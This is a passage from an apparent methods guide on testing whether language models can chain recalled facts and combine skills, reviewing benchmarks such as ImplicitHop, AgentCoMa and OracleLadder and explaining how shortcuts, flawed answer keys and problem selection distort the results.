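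A model can also guess the right answer from part of the question. For example, one asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer the United States because she is American, or because that country has hosted the Games most often. This guess is correct, because she was born in 1984, when the United States hosted. In other cases, a name in the question contains the answer. In one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples, the model has to get from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to its maker and then to the city where the maker is headquartered, which is also called Toyota.

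A two-hop question may also have only one real hop. Greenblatt points out that "the 17th US president" is such a common way of referring to Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him. The model could then answer a question about the 17th president's birthday by recalling little more than Johnson's birthday.

One control is to remove the information needed for the first hop. The Tesla question becomes "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which this person died?" If the model still answers radon, the original item doesn't show that it used Tesla's age. Another control keeps the first hop and removes the second relation, to test whether the model answers radon whenever Tesla is mentioned. The model may still have memorised the answers to items that pass both controls, so it also helps to combine facts that people rarely mention together.

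Greenblatt's questions follow this approach, linking ages at death, atomic numbers, award winners and the order in which US states joined the union. Each question form has many possible answers, so always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. No chain uses the same kind of question twice, which rules out trivial items such as "What element has the atomic number of oxygen?"

The share of items that a model gets right without knowing both parts gives a rough estimate of how common shortcuts are. In the worked example, the model was missing at least one part for 20 items and still got 4 of them right, or 20%. If shortcuts and guesses also worked on 20% of the chains whose parts the model knew but couldn't combine, then it combined the parts in only about 62% of all known chains, instead of the 70% it got right, and the gap would be about 38% instead of 30%. The estimate could be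 off because shortcuts may be more common for facts that the model knows well.

The two routes are hard to separate even when researchers look inside the network. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* describes work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who found circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that go through the bridge alongside others that skip it. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the bridge in questions that Llama 3 got right. When the model gave an antonym in Spanish, they could read the English antonym in the middle layers. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no readable trace of the director. The logit lens can miss information that a network stores in another form, but their experiments that changed the hidden states gave consistent results.

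### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

An evaluator can put the facts in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recall them. Comparing the results with those from questions the model answers from memory shows whether it has trouble chaining facts in general or only facts it has to recall.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared chaining facts from memory with chaining facts given in the prompt, as part of a study of 15 open models with reasoning off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 200 chains of each length. They removed any chain in which Wikidata directly links two entities that aren't neighbours in the chain, although such entities may still occur together in ordinary text. For the memory condition, they kept only chains in which the model could recall every fact. For the prompt condition, they replaced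 all the names with invented ones so the model couldn't use its memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations so it couldn't simply pick the only fact of the right kind.

The detailed results are for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When questions required chaining two facts, the models answered 100% correctly with the facts in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall the facts from memory. With three facts in the prompt, they were still correct at least 94% of the time. With four or more facts from memory, accuracy was at most 12%.

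Accuracy also fell on longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. Kimi's dropped from 99% with three facts to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six, and the other two models' accuracy fell to chance. So difficulty recalling facts explains the failures on two-hop questions but not those on the longest chains.

Accuracy with six facts was 36% to 71% when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, 4% to 29% when it used invented names, and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Detkov and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy with real names to using the prompt and memory together. Real names could also help simply by letting the model reject decoys that don't fit the question.

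A second test in *ImplicitHop* gave much lower scores, even though the prompt contained all the information needed. It listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, and the model had to name a node exactly two hops from a given one. The same three models could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a node two hops away only 9% to 40% of the time. Each node had three links on average, so a node chosen at random would be correct about 15% of the time.

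This is compatible with the perfect scores on two-fact chains because the network task is harder. Each entity in the Wikidata chains leads to only one next entity, whereas a node in the network usually has several neighbours. The model must also rule out any node linked directly to the starting one. Two tests with the same number of hops can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Among closed models, Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions from memory, and did better with filler tokens. Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and 5%, respectively. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt wrote the start of each answer for it and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt thinks there is a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning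 greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

Greenblatt also found that questions become much harder when one lookup depends on an earlier result. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when it had to add two recalled numbers, but 7.3% when it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. The second test used a slightly different mix of facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop, since Opus 4.5 knew nearly all the elements' atomic numbers.

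### Facts learned through fine-tuning

With real facts, nobody can be sure what a model saw in training, so *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* teaches models invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers created 693 such chains and trained four models on 30 wordings of each question. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought, to teach the models how to combine the facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts.

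The test consisted of two-hop questions about those 243 chains. The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly with a chain of thought. Without one, their accuracy was at chance. In the two models that could be examined more closely, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another chain, so these models weren't narrowly missing the right answer.

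Three changes to the set-up raised direct accuracy above chance:

- **Both facts in one training document.** The model could then answer some two-hop questions directly. This is weak evidence of chaining, because seeing Russ and Showing together may teach the model to associate them without using Hay.
- **Both facts in the prompt.** Llama 3 8B could combine them without further training, even with ten other chains in the prompt.
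- **One real fact.** The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and asked who created that person's favourite language. Nothing in earlier training could have linked the person to the answer.

The best evidence that models can chain facts without writing out the intermediate answer comes from tests that pair an invented fact with a real one. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It chained them unreliably, answering about 20% of the two-hop questions directly, while the product of the two recall rates suggests it would have answered about 65% if it had always combined the facts it knew.

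A test that used only separately taught facts would suggest that models can't chain facts at all without writing out the steps, while a test that used popular real facts might count shortcuts as chaining.

### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

One explanation is *late retrieval*. The network may find the bridge so late that too few layers remain to look up the second fact, or the second fact may be stored in layers it has already passed. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* cites work by Biran and colleagues (2024), who found that models often identify the bridge but don't use it for the next step. Researchers have also improved two-hop answers by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. This gives the network another chance to use the bridge, much as writing the bridge down does.

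Late retrieval can't easily explain a complete failure, though. If the two facts of each chain were stored at random depths, the first would come before the second about half the time, and models should get about half the questions right. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested the explanation directly by training Llama 3 8B to store first facts in its lower layers and second facts in higher ones. Direct answers stayed at chance. But this training also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at reasoning in writing, so the result doesn't rule out late retrieval. Training the model to represent the bridge in a middle layer also failed, because the model learned to do this only for the chains in its training data.

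Models may not work through the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They copied hidden states into a separate prompt and let the model continue from there, to see which entity the states contained. With more hops, the final answer often became readable in earlier layers than the bridge entities leading to it. On four-hop questions, Llama's final answer first appeared around layer 4 on average, and the first bridge entity between layers 5 and 6. The reversal did not appear on two-hop questions.

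Liu and colleagues suggest that the network recalls many related facts at once and then selects an answer from them. On this account, a model fails when the right fact isn't prominent enough among the others, even if it can recall that fact when asked for it alone. But a shortcut would also make the answer appear before the bridge, and they didn't limit the analysis to questions without shortcuts. Their results are therefore better evidence that some correct answers don't follow a strict order of hops than evidence of what happens when a model combines facts instead of using a shortcut.

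*Missing training* is a third explanation. A model may learn a fact in a form that lets it answer a question about the fact but not use it as the second step of a longer calculation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small transformers from scratch on made-up facts and two-hop questions about some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training, even if the first had not. When the second fact had appeared only alone, the models failed, however long training continued.

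Zhang and colleagues found that lower layers could retrieve an isolated fact completely, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use the bridge to look up the second fact, which they had never learned to do. Training the upper layers further on single facts, presented as hidden states, greatly improved the failing cases. This result is better evidence that the upper layers lacked training than the result of the paper's other remedy, which runs the hidden states through the same layers twice. The second pass also adds depth, so it should help even if the problem is late retrieval.

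A lack of relevant training would also explain the results with invented facts. Neither fact in the failed chains had been part of a two-hop question during training. In the chains with one real fact, the real fact came second, and it has probably appeared in many different contexts in ordinary training text. If this explanation is right, chains with a real first fact and an invented second one should fail. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* tested only the opposite order, so this prediction is still untested there.

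Some models that have only been pretrained can't combine even facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. Asked for the birth year of one of the second three, most models did no better than the 33% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of such reasoning early in training. The models in *ImplicitHop* handled two facts in the prompt without difficulty, so not all language models have this weakness.

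More than one of these explanations could be right. Missing training best fits the experiments with invented facts. Late retrieval may still limit models on real facts they have learned to use in both positions.

### Errors that remain when models reason

Writing out the intermediate answers removes much, but not all, of the difficulty. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions, with a separate question for each step. One asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different committees of three that can be formed from seven candidates. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate that N is 35, and find the party founded in 1933, which is Fine Gael.

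| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four answer options. On questions where the models got every separate step right, they averaged about 60% when answering directly and about 82% with a chain of thought. Missing knowledge may explain some of the remaining 18% of wrong answers, because a model can also guess a step correctly from four options. When the models had three of the four steps wrong, a chain of thought didn't help.

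The models made by far the most errors on the last step, even when they received the correct answers to the earlier ones. Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in later reasoning. But in the *Candida* example, the last step is two steps in one, because it requires a subtraction as well as a fact about Irish parties. A step's position in the chain may matter less than how much work it requires. Errors carried forward from earlier steps had a smaller effect. In direct answers, they raised the error rate on the last step from 28.3% to 33.0%.

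Reasoning models can also take more steps than a question needs. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people examine 1,080 answers from six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts contained the relevant documents, so the models didn't have to recall the facts. Each new document a model used counted as one hop. Extra hops were the most persistent error across models and datasets, especially on HotpotQA, whose prompts contain many distracting paragraphs. Models sometimes continued to irrelevant documents after finding everything they needed, or went off course before finishing the required steps.

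An extra hop isn't always a mistake, since a model may consult another document to check its answer. Even when the answer stays right, though, the extra hop uses more tokens. On MuSiQue, DeepSeek-R1 often answered correctly even though its reasoning didn't match the expected steps. Yadav and colleagues also found clearer failures, including wrong documents, missing steps and misread questions. An evaluator who reads the reasoning behind wrong answers should record whether the model recalled a wrong fact, skipped a hop, followed the wrong link, or reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Only the last of these errors is a reason to test whether stopping earlier would help.

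## How to test whether a model can combine different skills

Every hop in a chain of facts uses the same ability, recall, but many broader tasks mix abilities. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can combine common sense with arithmetic. For example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all the electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. How many items go into the cabinet? The model needs common sense to pick out the electrical items and arithmetic to add them up to 5.

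### Matching the parts to the whole

The evaluator writes one part for each skill and keeps as much of the original question as possible. For the commonsense part of the garage question, the evaluator leaves out the numbers and asks which items go into the cabinet. For the arithmetic part, the evaluator keeps the numbers, states that the drill, the cords and the leaf blower go into the cabinet, and asks how many items that is. The arithmetic part contains the correct result of the first step, like the second hop of a chained question.

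The full task may still be harder for reasons unrelated to combining skills. For example, it contains numbers that the commonsense part lacks, and irrelevant numbers can distract a model. A control version of the commonsense part includes these numbers but requires no calculation.

People should also answer both the single-skill questions and the questions that combine those skills. If they too do worse on the combined questions, those questions may be ambiguous, have wrong answer keys or need a step that neither single-skill question tests. A human score on the combined questions alone can't show this, because there is no single-skill score to compare it with.

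For AgentCoMa, 45 crowd workers answered 12 questions each without calculators, and nobody saw two questions from the same item. They correctly answered 84.4% of the commonsense parts, 89.4% of the arithmetic parts and 82.8% of the full questions combining both. Both parts were answered correctly on 78.9% of items. These results are good evidence that the full questions contain no hidden difficulty for people. Although 82.8% is higher than 78.9%, the results don't show that people find the full questions easier than the parts, because different people answered the two parts and each question got only one answer.

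### What AgentCoMa found

Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters on 180 items. The prompts contained two worked examples and an instruction to answer step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and for people.

| | Commonsense part | Arithmetic part | Both parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
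| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning 14.7B | 95.6 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3 | 94.4 | 88.9 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 90.6 | 80.6 | 72.2 | 34.4 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score on the wholes. It got both parts right on 162 items but the whole right on only 132, so it failed at least 30 questions whose parts it could answer. All 61 models had such a gap, from 13 to 41 points. The 16 models that the paper examines most closely had an average gap of 29 points.

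Distraction explains some of this gap. Putting the numbers back into the commonsense parts lowered the 16 models' average score on those parts from 88% to 81%, a drop about a quarter the size of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B lost 18 points, while Llama 3.3 70B lost only 2.

The parts may also reveal that the model has to select items. The commonsense part is explicitly about which items go into the cabinet, and the arithmetic part comes with the items already chosen. Only the whole requires the model to recognize that some items don't count. A model that added up everything in the garage would fail the whole and could still pass both parts. That failure would come from overlooking the choice, not from being unable to choose and add in the same answer.

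This doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap. Both worked examples in the prompt for the wholes begin by choosing among the options. Alazraki and colleagues also tried the self-ask prompt, with examples in which the first follow-up question is which options qualify, and the average gap shrank only from 29 to 27 points. In one failure they print in full, Llama 3.3 70B had to count the medals a user had earned for sports events with at least 20 athletes. The model correctly ruled out basketball in the commonsense part. In the whole, it again considered whether basketball qualified, but wrongly counted it on the grounds that a session includes several matches.

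A fourth question would test this directly by asking the model to "decide which of these items are electrical, then say how many items go into the cabinet." If accuracy rose to match accuracy on the separate parts, the models' main difficulty would be detecting that the question requires them to choose items. Such questions have to be written carefully. When Alazraki and colleagues asked GPT-4o for new questions, it repeatedly stated the commonsense fact in the question, for example that wool sweaters shouldn't be ironed.

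They also examined the neurons of two models and argue that, on whole questions, the models use the neurons for arithmetic and make little use of those for common sense. The neurons that contributed most to the answer to the whole question overlapped by 39% and 54% with those for the arithmetic part, but by only 3% and 10% with those for the commonsense part. However, the method selects neurons that contribute to the correct answer, and the whole question and its arithmetic part have the same correct answer and almost the same text. Their neurons would probably overlap even in a model that combined the two skills perfectly.

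AgentCoMa doesn't show whether reasoning narrows the gap, because the models could write out steps on every question. Models trained to reason had gaps as large as the other models did, but their weights also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Their answers were also capped at 2,048 tokens, which a long chain of thought can easily exceed. If a model reaches the cap more often on the combined questions than on the separate parts, the cap widens its gap. That could have happened to DeepSeek-R1 8B, and the share of unfinished answers on each kind of question would show whether it did.

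An appendix adds early results for eight commercial models from OpenAI and Google, with only 60 items for the OpenAI models. Scores on the wholes ranged from 28% to 72%. The appendix doesn't give the share of items with both parts right, but the part scores set limits on it. One model scored 92% and 94% on the parts, so it must have got both right on at least 86% of items. It got 71% of the wholes right, a gap of at least 15 points. The model with the best score on the wholes, 72%, got 88% right on each part, so its gap was between 4 and 16 points.

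### Chained problems and trained combinations

The models tested in AgentCoMa had an average gap of under one point on MultiArith, whose problems take two calculations. This is only weak evidence that models can combine two steps of the same kind without trouble. Most scores were close to 100%, and the problems have been public since 2015, so MultiArith was very unlikely to reveal a gap.

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) tested models on longer problems, made by joining pairs of grade-school problems from GSM8K so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. For example, the second problem might begin with a shop that sells X boxes, where X is the answer to the first. Many models solved fewer pairs than their scores on the separate problems predicted, and the gap tended to be larger in smaller and cheaper models. It remained even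 though the models wrote out their steps. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to current models.

Two papers from 2025 examine whether training can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. *OMEGA* uses math problems that software generates from templates. The researchers trained models on separate skills with reinforcement learning, then tested them on problems that needed those skills together. The training clearly improved the separate skills but helped much less with the combined problems.

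*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers first taught a model invented functions that change strings of text, one at a time, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that nest one function inside another. The model learned to handle nestings it had not practised, including deeper ones. The ability also carried over to a different kind of task if the model already had the basic skills for it. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

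These results are compatible if models learn to combine skills mainly by practising combinations. *OMEGA* trained the skills separately, while the other experiment rewarded the model for using two together. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with facts. Their small transformers could use a fact as a second hop only if it had been used that way in training. Nested functions are easier than the garage question in one respect, because the notation f(g(x)) specifies what to combine and in which order.

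### When the parts are seeing and solving

Answering a question about an image involves reading the image and working out the answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, built three versions of each question. For example, one question requires adding two values from a chart. In the *extract* version, the model sees the chart and the full question and must report the two values. In the *solve* version, it gets the correct values without the chart and must add them. In the *direct* version, it sees the chart and must give the sum. The full question in the extract version indicates what the values are for, and fixed rules can check the reported values exactly.

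The researchers used real charts and computer-generated scenes in which the two values are counts of objects. The last two columns show how many of the wrong direct answers came from questions where the model had passed both parts, and how often the model answered the direct question wrong when it had passed both parts.

| Images and model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Share of errors with both parts right | Failure rate when both parts are right |
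|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, InternVL3.5 8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 28.7% |
| Charts, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Scenes, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.3% | 94.5% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 54.2% |
| Scenes, Molmo2 7B | 20.9% | 99.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 57.7% |

The paper's main result is that 17.7% to 75.6% of errors, depending on the model, were failures to combine skills. That range is a poor guide to which model combines skills best. Molmo2 has the lowest share of such errors because it usually miscounts the objects, but when it can do both parts, it fails more often than any other model in the table. It also gave more right answers than right pairs of counts, which is possible because some questions only ask which of two counts is larger, and a model can answer those correctly even if a count is slightly wrong.

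Writing down the intermediate result seems to close much of this gap. After the researchers trained the models to write the values before the answer, the models got 92.5% to 98.1% of their earlier combination failures right. The models would probably have got some of these right after any further training, since the researchers had picked questions the models failed. In a fairer comparison, training the models to write the values first raised overall accuracy by 1.7 to 14.1 points more than training them on the same questions to write only the answer.

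*Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) studied models that only score how well a caption fits an image, so they can't reason in writing. In the combined test, a model must prefer a true caption with several elements, such as a dark brown sofa in a living room, over copies that each have one element changed. In the separate test, the model judges the same changes one at a time in short captions, and passes only if it gets all of them right. The gap between the tests was "real but partial". Models also got worse at recognising objects as a caption mentioned more of them, which is a weakness in a single skill.

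With five elements, a model that guesses will pass the combined test one time in 6 and the separate test one time in 32. The measured gap may therefore understate how much worse weak models do when they have to judge everything at once.

### OracleLadder, step by step

A model may be able to do each step of a mathematics problem but fail to work out which steps it needs. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced OracleLadder, which separates these two difficulties using *oracle help*, correct intermediate information that the evaluator gives to the model. GPT-5.4 read each problem with its solution and wrote a roadmap of *milestones*, intermediate results that software can check. The roadmap leaves out the last step because its result is the answer to the whole problem.

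One problem asks for the position of a point that moves along a line with constant acceleration $a$. The first milestone is the equation $dv/dt = a$. The second is its solution, $v = at + v_0$. To finish, the model has to integrate once more and get $s = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 + v_0t + s_0$. The test then has four stages:

1. **Milestones alone.** The model tries each milestone eight times and passes if it gets every one right at least once.
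2. **No help.** It tries the whole problem eight times.
3. **Roadmap.** It tries eight more times with a description of each milestone.
4. **Roadmap plus answers.** It tries eight more times with the descriptions and the correct result of each milestone.

One right answer in eight attempts counts as solving the problem at that stage. The diagnosis depends on the milestone test and on the least help that was enough:

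| Least help that was enough | Model solved every milestone alone | Model missed a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Solved directly | Solved directly |
| Roadmap | Trouble planning | Missing a step |
| Roadmap plus answers | Trouble carrying out the steps | Missing a step |
| Nothing was enough | Composition failure | Problem out of reach |

The help works because of its content. The researchers had trained one of the six models, a version of Qwen3-8B, on milestones as well as whole problems. It solved 96 of 354 problems without help, 123 with the roadmap, and 140 with both the roadmap and the answers. It solved only 78 with a roadmap from a different problem, and 96 with general advice to split the problem into steps.

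Composition failure was the most common diagnosis for the problems that a model could not solve directly. It covered 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model. A review by GPT-5.5 then attributed 22% to 29% of these cases to grading errors, such as a right answer that the software couldn't read. Without them, 24% to 37% of the problems remained. Four of the six models show the range:

| Model | Solved without help | Solved only with help | Composition failure | After removing grading errors |
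|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 20.9% | 48.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 21.5% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 11.3% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.5% | 15.0% | 33.3% | 24.3% |

The lower figures are probably still too high. Two of the researchers had separately read 100 problems that the milestone-trained model never solved, and found grading faults in some of them. The GPT-5.5 review covered 20 of the problems with faults but flagged only 6.

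The researchers also found a larger fault in 50 of the 100 problems they read. The roadmap lacked a step that the model needed, so the model didn't reach the solution even with all the milestone answers. Another 26 cases were grading errors, and 6 had other causes. The acceleration problem was one of the grading errors, because its reference answer was garbled. After the researchers fixed the answer, the model solved the problem without help in four of eight attempts.

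That leaves 18 cases that both readers judged to be real failures to combine skills. If the 100 problems are typical of all those the model never solved, such failures make up about 10% of the full set, compared with the 47% that the test classed as composition failures for this model. The true share could be higher, because the model still failed 28 of the 45 problems whose incomplete roadmaps GPT-5.4 rewrote, and some of these may also be failures to combine skills. Wang and colleagues put the upper limit at 74 of the 100.

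The 18 cases were also unreliable. When the researchers ran the same model again, it solved 11 of them, six without any help. They later lost access to that model and then gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, the problems, the roadmap and all the milestone answers. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts, and GPT-OSS-20B solved all 18. The researchers graded these answers by hand and found that five of the problems had defective reference answers. Together, these results show that most of the problems were solvable and that many of the recorded failures came from grading or chance, though another model's success doesn't prove that the first one could combine the steps.

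In one case, Qwen3-8B clearly failed to combine skills. It solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still got the area of a figure wrong in all eight attempts. With the same help, GPT-OSS-20B got the area right in six of eight attempts.

Every OracleLadder prompt asked for step-by-step work, so the paper doesn't compare models with and without reasoning. When the token cap rose from 4,096 to 16,384, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 42 more problems at some level of help and GPT-OSS-20B solved 39 more, while Llama 3.3 70B solved two fewer. Models that reason at length probably failed many problems under the smaller cap because they ran out of tokens before finishing.

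### Choosing problems that the model has already failed

Wang and colleagues included a problem in OracleLadder only if Qwen3-8B-Base had failed the whole problem eight times but solved each of its milestones at least once. This helps to find failures worth studying, but the resulting 354 problems are not a typical sample of mathematics problems, and they make the gap between solving milestones and solving whole problems look larger than it is.

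Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 equally difficult items, and it gets the parts right in 60% of attempts and the whole question right in 60%. There is no gap between its ability on the parts and on the whole. But after one attempt at each, about 240 items will have the parts right and the whole wrong by chance. An evaluator who keeps only these items will record 100% on the parts and 0% on the whole. If the model tries the same 240 items again, it will score about 60% on both.

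More attempts reduce this effect but don't remove it. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, and will then solve it at least once in eight new attempts about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this when they repeated their study on MATH-500. They chose 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times, and the model solved 16 of them in eight new attempts without help.

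Selecting the problems a model failed also selects those with wrong answer keys, because every model fails them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys and the model fails 10% of the other 970. The failed set will contain 30 problems with wrong keys and 97 with correct ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 3% to 24%. Unlike luck in the original screening, these wrong keys also affect other models tested on the same set.

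The results also depend on how finely the roadmap divides a problem. In the repeat studies, 0 of 35 MATH-500 problems and 1 of 38 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 counted as composition failures. Those roadmaps had about five milestones per problem instead of two, and Qwen3-8B could solve only 29% to 38% of the individual milestones. It almost never passed the milestone test, so the test classed nearly all the unsolved problems as out of reach. The low counts therefore aren't evidence that the weakness had disappeared.

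The same shift occurred when a second model wrote new roadmaps for some of the original problems. GPT-OSS-20B passed the milestone test on 35 of 39 problems with the original roadmaps but on only 2 with the new ones. Results on whether a roadmap gave enough help to solve a problem changed much less, so they are safer to compare between studies.

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing items without looking at the model's results and checking the answer keys first. If screening is necessary, the evaluator should use new attempts to score both the separate skills and the combined task, and should report how many items the screening removed.

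### A lasting weakness or a mix of causes

These studies can be read as evidence that language models have a lasting weakness in combining skills. *AgentCoMa* supports this reading best, because all 61 models had a gap, people did not, and other annotators had solved and checked each question before the researchers used it. *OMEGA* fits this reading too, since improving separate skills led to only limited gains on combined problems.

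The gap may instead come mostly from flawed items, missing steps and weak elicitation. This explanation is more convincing for OracleLadder's headline figures, because few of the audited cases held up on closer inspection. A small test with programming problems also supports it. The milestones were helper functions, and Wang and colleagues ruled out missing steps by accepting a roadmap only if its functions fitted together into a complete program that passed the tests. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B passed in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41% with the plan and 89% with the working functions. It solved every problem at least once with the functions, so no composition failures remained. However, the test had only 10 problems and one model, and putting finished functions together may be easier than finishing a proof or calculation.

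Flawed items can't explain AgentCoMa's gap as easily, because people did well on the same questions. Weak elicitation could still explain it. The vision models improved greatly after learning to write the intermediate values first. But the AgentCoMa models could already write down the chosen items before adding, and self-ask explicitly prompted them to. Either the models need training to use such steps well, or they make worse choices when a question also contains a calculation, as Llama 3.3 70B did with basketball.

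The weakness was probably real in the models of 2025 but smaller than the headline numbers, and practice on combinations can probably reduce it. To find out whether it persists, an evaluator could write new items like the garage question and test a current model several times on each separate part and each combined question, with thinking on and off and enough tokens to finish. If the gap appears only with thinking off, the model can combine the skills but needs written steps. If the gap remains with thinking on, the fourth question, which tells the model to choose first, would show whether the model overlooks the choice or makes it badly.

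## How to estimate success on a whole task from scores on its parts

A model that can combine two skills may still fail a task with dozens of steps, because it can go wrong at each one. Long tasks are slow and expensive to run, and if success is rare, an evaluator may run one many times without seeing the model succeed. Testing the steps separately is cheaper, but the evaluator then needs a way to estimate success on the whole task from those scores.

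### The product rule

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the model must get all of them right, and it gets step $i$ right with probability $p_i$. If the steps are independent, so that success or failure on one doesn't change the chances on the others, then

$$P(\text{whole task}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

When every step has the same success rate $p$, this becomes $p^n$. For a task with 32 steps, small differences in $p$ have large effects:

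| Success rate per step | Success rate over 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

Errors in measuring $p$ grow in the same way. If a model gets 97 of 100 test steps right, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. For a 32-step task, the estimated chance of success then ranges from 6% to 82%.

The rule works best when the steps are nearly identical. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Tower of Hanoi, where every step is the same kind of move. It recommends estimating the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before starting a full run. The error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew, so a sample from a small puzzle gave a good estimate for a large one. Most tasks are less uniform, and an agent (a model that acts over many steps, usually with tools)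 may be able to retry a step or find a way around it.

### One hard step

To estimate success on a whole task, an evaluator should multiply the success rates of the individual steps. Using the average rate for every step hides the steps most likely to fail, and always gives too high an estimate when the rates differ. For example, if a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps and 10% of the time on the last one, its average is 96%. Raising that average to the 32nd power predicts 29% success on the whole task, but the product of the actual rates is 7%.

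*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on office-style jobs that require requests to simulated online services. The models did each subtask alone and in chains of up to 20 subtasks in the same simulated environment. They passed 93% of single subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding two environments where no model finished the full chain.

Most of that drop came from two of the nine remaining environments, where models passed 4% and 18% of the chains. In the other seven, they passed about 92%, almost the same as on single subtasks. In those two environments, models nearly always brought the simulated service to the correct final state and then gave an answer that the grader rejected. Either the last step was unusually hard there, or the grader was unusually strict. In both cases, the last step explains much more of the drop than the number of steps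 does.

### Failures that come together

Multiplying the scores on single subtasks gave a predicted pass rate of 41% for the 20-subtask chains in those nine environments, far below the actual 74%. For chains of only two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. First, the grader checked only the final result and the earlier subtasks it depended on, so a model could pass a chain without completing every subtask. Second, a model that does well on the early part of an environment tends to do well on the later part too. The grading probably explains much of the gap, because successful runs used a median of 14 requests and other actions for 20 subtasks, which suggests that models skipped some of them. The product rule would give a success rate of 74% for about seven subtasks of the same average difficulty.

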